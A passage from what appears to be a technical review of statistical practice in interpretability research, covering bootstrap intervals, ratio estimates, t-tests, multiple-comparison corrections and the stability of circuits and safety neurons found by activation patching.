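Even at temperature 0, where a model should always write the most probable token, between 5% and 12% of prompts received more than one label across five repeats. This is probably partly because calculations on graphics processors aren't perfectly reproducible. One model, Qwen 2.5, wrote exactly the same answer five times for only 17.6% of prompts. The judge also contributed, giving different labels for 9 of the 154 prompts with five identical answers. Studies that always take the most probable token, as Chen and colleagues did, may therefore contain some of this noise.

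The bar for counting a prompt in that quarter was low, since one deviating label in 20 was enough. For Llama 3.1, a single randomly chosen answer matched the majority label 92.5% of the time, according to a second judge. This noise matters a great deal for claims about individual prompts, and much less for averages over many.

Miller separates the two sources of variation. If a model answers each of $n$ prompts $K$ times, the variance of its average score is

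$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right),$$

where $x$ is a prompt's expected score and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of single answers to prompt $i$. Suppose the prompts' refusal probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$ is 1/6. For 200 prompts, the standard error of the refusal rate is 3.5 percentage points with one answer per prompt and 2.5 with four. It stays above 2.0 however many answers the researcher samples, and beyond that only more prompts help.

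Miller advises against lowering the temperature to 0 to remove the noise, unless the researcher wants to study the model's behaviour at that temperature. Suppose the model's first token decides whether it refuses. At temperature 0, the model always refuses a prompt with a refusal probability of 0.6 and always complies with one at 0.4. In the example, this triples the variance between prompts from 1/12 to 1/4, so the standard error is 3.5 points again, and sampling more answers per prompt can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the average. If the refusal probabilities are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the refusal rate rises from 67% to 75%. Measuring the probability of the first token directly avoids sampling, but it leaves out the rest of the answer.

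A judge's random errors average out over many prompts, but a consistent bias doesn't. Larsen had two judges label about 35,000 answers from two of the models. The judges agreed on 89.1% of the labels, but one counted 87% of the answers as refusals and the other 80%. The standard error of a refusal rate over 876 prompts is a little more than one percentage point, so the choice of judge mattered far more than the choice of prompts.

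Chang and colleagues found a larger bias in WildGuard, the classifier that Joad and colleagues also used. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 0.528 on jailbreak prompts. Testing more prompts would not have revealed this bias. The researchers audited a sample of the labels and corrected the rate to 0.278, with an interval from 0.230 to 0.324.

Subtracting the unpatched refusal rate from the patched rate cancels WildGuard's bias only if the bias is the same in both. If WildGuard's only errors were missed refusals, it missed about 35% of all refusals. A patch that raised the true refusal rate by 0.30 would then appear to raise it by only 0.20. To include this uncertainty in the confidence interval, researchers need human labels for a random sample of both patched and unpatched answers.

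### Redrawing the data

Formulas exist for averages, but not always for medians, ratios or overlaps. For those, researchers often use the bootstrap, which treats the data as a stand-in for the population they came from. For an average effect over 200 prompts it works as follows:

1. Draw 200 prompts from the 200 with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the average effect on the redrawn prompts from the stored results.
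3. Repeat this many times. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, recommends at least 10,000 repetitions when accuracy matters.
4. Use the standard deviation of these averages as the standard error, or the range of their middle 95% as the interval. The latter is called a percentile interval.

The standard deviation in the last step is already the standard error of the average. Dividing it by the square root of the number of redraws is a mistake, and an easy one to make because the formula $s/\sqrt n$ looks similar. If the bootstrap gives 0.27 after 1,000 redraws, dividing by $\sqrt{1000}$ reduces it to 0.0085 and the half-width of the interval from 0.53 to 0.017. With 100,000 redraws the half-width would shrink another tenfold, although the researcher had collected no new data. As Hesterberg explains, more redraws give a smoother picture of the bootstrap distribution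 but don't change its spread.

Published intervals don't always come with enough detail to tell how they were calculated. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) bootstrapped patching results in small image-recognition networks, using 50 samples of 500 images. It reported values such as 1.27 ± 0.18 but didn't give the formula for the range. Readers need to know whether the range was divided by $\sqrt{50}$, because that would make it about seven times narrower.

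Each bootstrap redraw should follow the way the researchers collected the data. If the prompts come from 20 templates, each redraw should pick 20 templates with replacement and keep all their prompts. For several runs tested on the same prompts, *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky et al., 2021) proposes the Multi-Bootstrap, which redraws runs and prompts separately, then averages over every combination of redrawn run and redrawn prompt. A bootstrap of a patching effect must use the same redrawn runs and prompts for the patched and unpatched scores.

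For the earlier example with 5 runs and 200 prompts, where the true standard error was 0.47, the three options give on average about the following:

| What the bootstrap redraws | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 0.18 |
| Prompts only | 0.43 |
| Runs and prompts | 0.48 |

Redrawing only the runs gives a standard error of 0.18 rather than the formula's 0.20, because the bootstrap underestimates the standard error of a mean by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$. This hardly matters for 200 prompts, but for five runs the factor is 0.89. Hesterberg also warns that percentile intervals are too short in small samples because, unlike t intervals, they aren't widened to allow for the sample size. For the five invented harm scores, a percentile interval would have a half-width of about 0.34, compared with 0.53 for the t interval. With so few runs, the t interval is the better choice for an average.

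Sellam and colleagues show how much the choice of what to redraw can matter. They pretrained BERT, an early Google language model, with 25 seeds and compared two ways of reducing its gender bias, using test sentences about 60 occupations. One method's bias score was 0.064 lower than the other's. Redrawing both seeds and occupations gave a p-value of 0.132, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Redrawing only the occupations gave 0.053, and redrawing only the seeds gave 0.005, which most researchers would report as a clear result.

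### The share of safety recovered

Confidence intervals for ratios need particular care because a modest error in a small denominator changes the ratio greatly. The share of safety recovered is such a ratio, $N/D$, where $N$ is the patch's change in harm score and $D$ is the gap between the unpatched and safety-trained models.

One way to find an interval is to ask which values of the share, $R$, are compatible with the data. If the share really is $R$, then $N - RD$ should be close to zero. Suppose that $N$ and $D$ have independent errors with the same standard error $e$. The interval then contains every $R$ for which

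$$|N - RD| \le 1.96\,e\,\sqrt{1+R^2}.$$

This is called Fieller's method. The first two rows of the table use the Beavertails scores for Chen and colleagues' instruction-tuned Llama-2 and Gemma models, and the third row is invented. The standard error of 0.4 is assumed in all three.

| Gap $D$ | Change from the patch $N$ | Share recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4 | 9.6 | 102% | 91% to 115% |
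| 5.4 | 4.4 | 81% | 64% to 102% |
| 1.0 | 0.81 | 81% | 3% to 418% |

The second and third rows have the same share and the same measurement error, but the third is practically useless. If the gap were smaller than 0.78, the gap's confidence interval would include zero, and the share would have no finite confidence interval.

The errors in $N$ and $D$ aren't independent, because both differences contain the unpatched score. A bootstrap accounts for this if each resample uses the same prompts for all three models and recomputes the whole ratio. It doesn't fix the instability of a ratio whose denominator is close to zero.

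The estimate also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the gaps on three prompts are 10, 8 and 0.1, and the patch changes the scores by 8, 7 and 0.5. Dividing the totals gives 15.5/18.1, or 86%. Averaging the three separate ratios gives 223%, because the third prompt has a ratio of 5 even though both models gave almost equally safe answers to it.

Chang and colleagues' study shows how a small denominator can make a ratio uncertain. The correlation between models fell by 0.173 when they did not share a pretraining run, and by a further 0.032 when they did not share pretraining data either. The first drop was 5.4 times the second, with an interval from 4.0 to 7.2. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the denominator, which had an interval from 0.024 to 0.043. Dividing 0.173 by those two values gives 7.2 and 4.0. Anyone who reports a share or a multiple should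 therefore also report the two differences used to calculate it.

### Intervals for stability itself

Stability studies often report the average Jaccard index between the lists of components from different runs. Five runs form ten pairs, but the ten values aren't independent, since each run belongs to four pairs and one unusual run lowers all four values.

Suppose every pair among runs A, B, C and D has a Jaccard index of 0.90, and run E has an index of 0.60 with each of them. The average over the ten pairs is 0.78. A bootstrap that redraws the ten values gives an interval from 0.69 to 0.87, but it treats the four low values as independent when they all come from run E. Another set of five runs might contain no such run, or two.

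The bootstrap should therefore redraw runs and recompute the average over the resulting pairs, leaving out any pair made of two copies of the same run. A redraw such as A, A, B, D, E contains one such pair, and its Jaccard index is always 1. On average, two of the ten pairs are of this kind, and including them would raise the average from 0.78 to about 0.82. Without them, the interval runs from 0.60 to 0.90, the whole range of the data. About a third of the redraws don't contain run E.

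A quick check by hand is to leave out one run at a time. The average is 0.90 without run E and 0.75 when any other single run is left out. The jackknife, a relative of the bootstrap, gives a standard error of 0.12 from these five averages. Treating the ten pairs as independent gives 0.05.

Bootstrapping the prompts can produce even more pairs without adding any runs. Méloux and colleagues redrew the prompts 100 times, searched for a circuit each time, and reported an average pairwise Jaccard index of 0.561 across their models and tasks. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable under this test. Each set of 100 circuits forms 4,950 pairs, but all 100 circuits come from one trained model and one original set of prompts. Dividing the spread of the pairwise values by $\sqrt{4950}$ would be the same mistake as dividing a bootstrap standard deviation by the square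 root of the number of redraws.

When a study has several levels, it is safest to resample units at the highest level that was sampled independently. Chang and colleagues had 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs on each and two rounds of safety training per run. This gave 300 pairs of models that shared a dataset but not a pretraining run. To put an interval on the average correlation over these pairs, 0.811, they resampled the datasets rather than the pairs and obtained 0.804 to 0.817.

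## What can a t-test on patching outcomes show?

A t-test can show that patching one set of components changed the average outcome more than patching another set did, by more than the choice of prompts is likely to explain. In many patching studies, even an extremely small p-value can't show that the result would hold for other random control sets or for a newly trained model, because the data contain only one control set and one model.

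### Paired and unpaired tests

Suppose researchers patch a selected set of components, then patch a random control set, and score the answers to the same $n$ prompts both times. Let $d_i$ be the harm score on prompt $i$ with the selected set patched, minus the score with the random set patched. The null hypothesis is that these differences average zero over the whole population of prompts. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

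$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt n},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. If the null hypothesis is true, $t$ follows a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The p-value is the probability that this distribution gives a value at least as far from zero as the observed one.

In a hypothetical example, the mean difference over 200 prompts is −5 and the standard deviation of the differences is 8. The standard error is $8/\sqrt{200} = 0.57$, so $t$ is −8.8 and the p-value is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. The 95% confidence interval runs from −6.1 to −3.9.

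This paired test assumes that the average difference is roughly normally distributed and that the prompts are independent draws from the population. The first assumption is usually safe with 200 prompts, even if the individual differences are skewed. Prompts written from a few templates violate the second.

Welch's test treats the two sets of scores as unrelated samples:

$$t = \frac{\bar x_1 - \bar x_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}.$$

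Welch's t-test allows the two samples to have different variances and sizes. It suits comparisons between two groups of separately trained models, or between patches scored on different prompts. When both patches use the same prompts, Welch's test does not account for the pairing. Suppose the harm scores in the invented case have a standard deviation of 8 under each patch and a correlation of 0.5. The differences then also have a standard deviation of 8, but the standard error is 0.80 in Welch's test and 0.57 in the paired test. Welch's statistic is closer to zero, at −6.25, and its p-value is about 10⁻⁹, two million times the paired value. With a mean difference of −1.3, the paired test would give p = 0.02 and Welch's test p = 0.11.

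A p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. With 10,000 prompts, a mean difference of −0.2 would give p = 0.01, although 0.2 points is about 2% of the gap between the instruction-tuned and safety-trained Llama-2 models of Chen and colleagues. With ten prompts, a difference of −5 would give p = 0.08. Readers can't tell from the p-value alone whether a patch matters, so they need the difference and its confidence interval.

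### What counts as one observation

The unit of analysis in the invented case is the prompt, so the result applies to new prompts of the same kind, with the same model, selected set and random set. If random sets differ a lot in their effects, the one in the study may have been unusual, and testing more prompts would only measure its effect more precisely. Suppose the mean effects of random sets have a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error for a comparison with random sets in general is then $\sqrt{0.57^2 + 2^2} = 2.1$, and the ratio of effect to standard error drops from 8.8 to 2.4. A study with a single random set can't estimate how much the effects vary between random sets.

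Pooling the results of several training runs causes a similar problem. Suppose researchers repeat safety training five times, test each model on its own sample of 200 prompts, and enter all 1,000 differences into one t-test. Differences from the same run tend to resemble each other because they come from the same model. If their correlation within a run is $\rho$ and each run has $m$ prompts, the effective number of observations is

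$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{1{,}000}{1 + 199 \times 0.05} \approx 91$$

for a correlation of only 0.05. More prompts per run would hardly help, since five runs can never be worth more than $5/0.05 = 100$ independent observations.

With the same mean of −5 and standard deviation of 8, the pooled test gives $t = -19.8$ and a p-value around 10⁻⁷³. The correct standard error is $8/\sqrt{91} = 0.84$, which reduces $t$ to −6.0. The claim is about training runs, and with only five of them the statistic has four degrees of freedom, so the p-value is 0.004. The simplest correct method is to average the differences within each run and do the t-test on the five averages. If all five runs are tested on the same prompts, extending the claim to new prompts as well requires the variance formula for runs and prompts from the previous section.

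### The safety-neuron p-values

Chen and colleagues report p-values comparing safety neurons with random neurons, and say they "conducted a t-test" on the harm scores. In that passage, they don't specify whether the test was paired, how many scores it included, or how many sets of random neurons those scores came from.

The observations in the t-test were almost certainly answers to individual prompts, so the p-values apply to new prompts for the models in the study. For a paired test on 200 prompts, the reported p-values correspond to $t$ statistics between about 5.0 and 9.7, which is plausible. Comparing five training runs with safety neurons patched against five with random neurons patched would leave at most eight degrees of freedom, and the smallest reported p-value, 1.67 × 10⁻¹⁸, would then require a $t$ statistic of about 400. Even with a difference of ten points in harm score, roughly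 the largest effect of patching on Beavertails, the five runs in each group would need a standard deviation of about 0.04 points. Separate training runs are unlikely to agree that closely.

The choice of control also limits the conclusion. The safety neurons are those whose activations differed most between the two models, so a random set from the same layers contains mostly neurons whose activations hardly differ, and patching it leaves the network almost unchanged. The t-test therefore rules out that patching any 20,000 neurons would have made the answers safer, but not that many other changes of the same total size would have. A stricter control would patch the same 20,000 neurons but shuffle the activation changes among them within each layer, which would keep the size of the intervention but destroy its pattern.

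### Ranking the selected set among random sets

A better way to generalise beyond one random set is to draw many. Researchers patch $B$ random control sets and count how many have an effect at least as large as the selected set's. Writing $T_{\text{sel}}$ for the effect of the selected set and $T_b$ for that of random set $b$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{sel}}\}}{B+1}.$$

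*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues for treating interpretability findings as statistical estimates, recommends this formula. Under the null hypothesis, the selected set is one more random draw, so each of the $B+1$ sets is equally likely to have the largest effect. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the selected set itself and keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any $B$. The formula doesn't require a normal distribution.

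With $B$ random sets, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.05 for 19 sets and 0.0099 for 100. An effect that barely exceeds all the random ones gets the same p-value as one ten times larger, so researchers should also report the size of the gap. The main drawback is the amount of computation. For the token-by-token patching of Chen and colleagues, one set takes up to 51,200 model runs for 200 answers, so 19 random sets could take almost a million.

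*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) shows how much control sets can differ. The paper identifies attention heads responsible for induction, in which a model that has seen token A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. Xu selected heads by how strongly they attended to the relevant token, then compared the effect of disabling them with the effect of disabling the same number of other heads in the same layers. Each control originally used one random seed, and Xu then drew eight more control sets for each of three models. The table gives the share of 2,000 test sequences on which the model's top prediction was correct.

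| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heads disabled | 4.05% | 1.00% | 4.80% |
| Original control set | 36.05% | 0.90% | 6.55% |
| Mean of eight new control sets | 8.02% | 1.12% | 6.73% |
| Standard deviation of the eight | 8.20 points | 0.40 points | 3.49 points |
| Range of the eight | 0.65% to 28.30% | 0.75% to 1.95% | 3.85% to 15.60% |

In Pythia 1B, disabling the original random heads appeared to raise accuracy by 32 points, but disabling the eight new sets raised it by only 4 points on average. The standard error of that average was 2.9 points, so a t-test over sets gives p = 0.21. A test of the original result over the 2,000 sequences would put the increase about 28 standard errors above zero, which would look like overwhelming evidence that the heads in those layers interfere with induction. Xu looked for a mechanism behind the original result and found none.

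Disabling the selected heads reduced accuracy to between 0 and about 0.05% in all three models, lower than disabling any of the nine control sets did. The rank test gives p = 0.1 for each model, the smallest value possible with nine control sets. If the selected heads were no different from random ones, the probability of them producing the lowest accuracy in all three models would be 1 in 1,000. A comparison based on means and standard deviations would have missed this difference in Pythia 1B, where accuracy with the selected heads disabled was only one standard deviation below the control average. The normal distribution fits these results poorly because accuracy can't fall below zero and a few control sets had very high values.

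Xu advises using at least five control seeds when the control effect is large or has an unexpected sign, and considers one seed adequate when the effect is small. This is risky, because a single control near the baseline doesn't show how much the others vary. Pythia 1B had control sets on both sides of its 4.05% baseline, so one seed could easily have given a reassuring result. For a smaller selection of heads in the same model, the single control was close to the baseline, at 4.40%.

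### Testing many components at once

Many searches patch every component separately, as Zhou and colleagues did with 1,024 attention heads. If no head had any effect and a researcher tested each at the 0.05 level, about 51 would appear significant. The same test on all 352,256 neurons would give about 17,600 false positives, nearly as many as the 20,000 safety neurons. Chen and colleagues didn't test neurons individually, but a researcher who did would need to correct for multiple comparisons.

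The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 1,024 heads the threshold becomes 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, so a head needs a $t$ statistic of about 4.1 instead of 2.0. This keeps the probability of any false positive below 5%, but it misses many weaker effects. The rank test also needs at least 20,479 random draws for its smallest possible p-value to reach the threshold.

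Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the components reported, for example to 5%. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05\,k/m$. It then reports the components with the $k$ smallest p-values.

Suppose we test ten heads, and five have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.03, while the rest are above 0.2. Without correction, five are significant at the 0.05 level. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits for the first five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so four remain significant. Bonferroni uses a limit of 0.005 for every head, which leaves two. Which correction to use depends on the purpose. A monitor that reads 1,500 neurons can still work if 75 of them are irrelevant, but someone who claims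 that one particular head controls refusal needs the stricter Bonferroni correction.

### Selecting and testing on the same prompts

Corrections for multiple testing don't help if researchers use the same prompts to pick a set of components and to test that set as a whole. Suppose all 1,024 heads have a true average effect of zero, but each head's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 8. Over 200 prompts, each head's estimated average has a standard error of 0.57. By luck alone, the ten heads with the lowest averages will seem to reduce the harm score by about 1.5 points each.

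If the effects add up and vary independently between heads, patching all ten on the same prompts will seem to reduce the score by about 15 points, with a standard error of 1.8, even though the expected effect on new prompts is zero. The $t$ statistic is −8.4, nearly as large as in the invented case at the start. Random control sets wouldn't expose the error, because their heads weren't chosen for their measured effects on these prompts.

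Neuroscientists have made the same mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work from 2009 on how such analyses inflated reported correlations between brain activity and behaviour. The remedy is to select components on one set of prompts and test them on another. Splitting 200 prompts in half raises the standard error of the test by 41%, a modest loss of precision that is worth accepting to avoid this bias. When a component does have an effect, testing on new prompts also corrects the tendency of the top-ranked estimates to be too large.

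Chen and colleagues largely avoided the problem by ranking neurons on prompts from the safety training data and testing them on other benchmarks. However, they chose the number 20,000 after seeing the results on Beavertails. This probably matters little, since the harm score fell gradually and they chose only one number. The other three benchmarks provide a cleaner test of that choice.

### Testing whether a circuit is sufficient, necessary and minimal

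A comparison with random components tests only part of what researchers usually mean when they claim to have found a circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the rest into five tests and applies them to six published circuits. Two are synthetic, from networks compiled from a known program. The other four come from trained models and perform tasks that don't involve safety: continuing repeated sequences (induction), completing variable names in a Python docstring, identifying indirect objects, and choosing a year later than a given one (greater-than).

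In the sufficiency test, every edge outside the circuit carries activations from a corrupted prompt, and the researchers measure how far the circuit's score is from the full model's. They repeat this for 100 random circuits, built from random paths through the network. The null hypothesis is that the published circuit is closer to the model than at most 90% of random circuits. Rejecting it at the 0.05 level requires the published circuit to be closer than at least 96 of the 100. With 100 random circuits, the rank test has the same threshold, although its null hypothesis is that the published circuit is itself a random draw.

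Shi and colleagues also varied the size of the random circuits. The induction and docstring circuits were significantly better than random circuits containing 30% of the model, and the indirect-object and greater-than circuits did better than random circuits containing 90% of it. Researchers could make a similar comparison for safety neurons by enlarging the random set until it restored as much safety as the selected 20,000 neurons. If that took 200,000 random neurons, for example, the result would be easier to interpret than a p-value.

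The test of partial necessity works in the other direction. It corrupts the circuit's own edges and checks whether this does more damage than corrupting a random circuit of the same size. The remaining three tests are more demanding:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often. The null hypothesis is that the circuit's share of wins is between 40% and 60%.
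- Independence: with the circuit corrupted, the rest of the model should retain no information about the task, so its scores should be statistically independent of the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge should change the score more than removing an irrelevant edge. For comparison, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove edges from those. They apply a Bonferroni correction over the edges tested.

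| Test | Induction | Docstring | Indirect object | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Independence | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Minimality | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Partial necessity, against circuits from the rest of the model | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Partial necessity, against circuits from the whole model | passes | fails | passes | passes |

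Both synthetic circuits passed the three demanding tests, so the standard can be met. The minimality failures were large. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit with little effect on how well the circuits matched the model. A list of components can do far better than chance and still contain many that contribute little. Chen and colleagues' comparison with random neurons resembles a sufficiency test, so it provides no evidence on whether all 20,000 neurons are needed.

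In the necessity tests of the indirect-object and greater-than circuits, corrupting the entire model did less damage than corrupting the circuit alone. This happened when the replacement activations came from a similar prompt with different key words, but not when Shi and colleagues set activations to zero. They conclude that damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

Passing the equivalence test can also be weak evidence, because a circuit passes whenever the test fails to reject the null hypothesis. Suppose a circuit outperforms the model on 15 of 20 prompts. That share, 75%, is well outside the permitted range, but the p-value is 0.13, so the circuit passes. It would clearly fail with 150 wins in 200 prompts, so a small dataset makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real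 difference. The same caution applies to reports that random neurons have "no effect". A confidence interval around zero shows how large an effect the study could have missed.

### Controls on untrained networks

Comparing the selected components with random ones from the same trained network can show whether the selected ones are special within it, but not whether the whole procedure would also produce a convincing result where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis without a correction for multiple testing found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper proposes running the full interpretability analysis on networks with random weights and using the results as the control draws in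 the rank test.

Its own experiments use linear probes instead of patching. In one, probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing. But probes on 100 randomly initialised copies also did well, and probes on the trained model did not do significantly better at any layer. Word identity alone carries a lot of information about sentiment, and some of that information survives passing through random layers. In a second experiment, on parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks.

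A third experiment used Pythia-160m to predict the locations of places from their names. The input embeddings already explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates. When the embeddings were kept and the later layers randomised, the figure fell to about 38% at the last layer. The trained model's final layers did clearly better, so training had added something. Comparing the layers only with guessing would have credited them with information that was already in the input.

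A network with fully random weights is a poor control for safety patching, because it writes nonsense and has no safe behaviour to restore. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other options, including partly trained networks, randomising a single block and shuffling labels. Shuffling labels would suit the safety-neuron study well. Researchers could swap the better and worse answers in a random half of the 42,537 training pairs, repeat DPO, and rank the neurons as before. Training would still change the network, but not consistently towards safety.

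They could then patch the top 20,000 neurons on this list with activations from the real safety-trained model. If that restored about as much safety as patching the original list, the neurons on the original list would mainly be ones that any preference training changes. The large overlap between the safety and helpfulness lists makes this plausible. Each control draw would need another round of DPO, and 19 rounds would be enough to reach a p-value of 0.05.

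## How much do the components found in one model depend on the prompts and the method?

Searching the same trained model twice, with different prompts or a different method, often yields different components. The evidence is clearest for circuits of a few dozen edges or fewer, where the results of two searches can easily differ on 40% of the edges. Lists of safety neurons have been more stable in the few studies that repeated the search. In both cases, quite different lists can perform about equally well, so good performance doesn't show that a list is the only one that works.

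### From noisy scores to unstable circuits

In their ICML 2026 paper, Méloux and colleagues trace much of the instability to the scores used to select a circuit's edges. The standard deviation of an edge's exact patching effect was often about half its mean, and that of a gradient-based approximation often exceeded the mean. Researchers use the approximation because exact patching takes too much compute. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately. Exact scores need two model runs per edge and prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the outcome changes with that activation. This scores all edges in a few runs, but it is accurate only if the outcome changes linearly with the activation.

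Noise in the scores matters most for edges near the cut-off. Suppose two edges have true mean scores of 1.00 and 0.95, and only one of them fits into the circuit. If each score varies independently between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, the weaker edge scores higher in 24% of samples of 100 prompts. With a standard deviation of 1.0, it scores higher in 36% of samples of 100 prompts and 13% of samples of 1,000.

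Méloux and colleagues measured the effect on whole circuits using EAP-IG, a more accurate version of EAP, on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were indirect object identification, greater-than (choosing a later year), and subject-verb agreement (choosing a singular or plural verb). They varied the prompts by taking 100 bootstrap samples of the original dataset, creating new datasets with the same generator, and paraphrasing. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

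| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, indirect object | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
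| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Published average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |
| Average of the first five rows | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The published averages aren't quite comparable, because the one for paraphrases leaves out subject-verb agreement. That task has the most stable circuits under the bootstrap, with a perfect score for GPT-2 small, whose circuit usually had a single edge. On the five combinations that all three columns cover, the bootstrap average drops to 0.43. At that average, two searches that find circuits of equal size share about 60% of their edges.

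The bootstrap changed the circuits more than new datasets did, which is surprising because the average score of an edge should vary about as much between two bootstrap samples as between two new datasets of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to shifts in the prompts than to sampling noise. But new datasets contain sampling noise too, so the gap probably comes from another difference in the set-up, such as the number of prompts. Error rates were also higher with the bootstrap. For Llama-3.2-1B on indirect objects, circuits from bootstrap samples gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. The figure of 0.561 is therefore a poor guide to how much a fresh sample of prompts would change a circuit.

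A circuit search can return many of the same edges each time even when those edges reproduce little of the model's behaviour. The agreement circuits in the two Llama models had some of the highest bootstrap values, at 0.66 and 0.69, but their answers differed from the full model's on 75% to 80% of prompts.

### What a low index means for a small circuit

Many of these circuits are so small that a difference of one or two edges can lower their Jaccard index substantially. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven combinations of settings returned circuits of between 3 and 33 edges. Two six-edge circuits have an index of 5/7, or 0.71, if they differ in one edge, and 0.5 if they differ in two. By comparison, replacing two neurons on a list of 20,000 would leave the index at 0.9998.

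The most striking figure in the paper comes from changing two settings at once for the greater-than task: whether the search combines an edge's scores by their sum or their median, and whether replacement activations are averages or come from a corrupted prompt. The resulting circuit had a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the reference circuit, the median of the seven, which means they shared three edges. But the index could not have exceeded 0.36 (10/28), because the resulting circuit had 10 edges and the reference circuit had 28.

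Seven of the ten edges were still missing from the larger circuit, so the settings changed which edges were included as well as how many. Both circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts, so neither is preferable by this measure. Méloux and colleagues warn in a plain-language summary that two researchers studying the same model and task could easily reach completely different conclusions, which is a fair warning about the edges they would list.

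An even lower index can occur when one circuit contains the other. For indirect objects in Llama-3.2-1B, one method returned a circuit of 448 edges, whose Jaccard index with a 7-edge reference circuit was 0.016. This equals 7/448, so the larger circuit included all seven reference edges, and the low index reflects the difference in size.

Some edges also keep reappearing. Méloux and colleagues varied the prompts and all the settings together for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, which gave them 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges ever appeared, whereas 330 random circuits of 20 edges each would contain about 6,000 different edges between them. Half of the 464 edges were in at least 10% of the circuits and 94 were in at least 30%, but only a handful were in more than 80%. The most frequent edge, from one of the last feed-forward blocks to the output, was in 92%. A researcher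 could be fairly confident about such an edge without trusting any single circuit as a whole.

The components found also depend on the choice of corrupted input. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings, the circuits they found in GPT-2 small changed with the strength of the noise. An edge that matters for small changes to the input needn't matter for large ones.

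None of the three tasks involves safety. Each has a short prompt and a narrow set of correct next words, whereas a refusal can take many forms and depends on the meaning of the whole request. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that instability may look different in open-ended answers. Their results are a good reason to test the stability of safety components, but they don't measure it.

### Reducing the noise in the scores

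Some of the instability comes from the approximation and not from the model. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a score that removes part of it. EAP-IG uses integrated gradients: it moves the input from the corrupted to the clean prompt in $K$ small steps and averages the gradient along the way. If $a^k$ is the edge's activation after $k$ steps and $g^k$ is the gradient at that point, the score is

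$$I_{\text{IG}} = \frac{a^K-a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k.$$

Every step has the same weight, even if the activation hardly changes in some steps and jumps in others. Conductance multiplies each gradient by the change in activation during that step:

$$I_{\text{cond}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k).$$

In an invented example with two steps, the outcome is the sum of separate contributions from two edges. Edge A's activation rises quickly in the first step, when the outcome is insensitive to it, and slowly in the second. Edge B's activation rises by the same amount in each step, and the outcome is equally sensitive to it in both.

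| | Activation at steps 0, 1 and 2 | Gradients | Integrated gradients | Conductance | Exact patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge A | 0, 0.8, 1.0 | 1, then 6 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Edge B | 0, 0.5, 1.0 | 3, then 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

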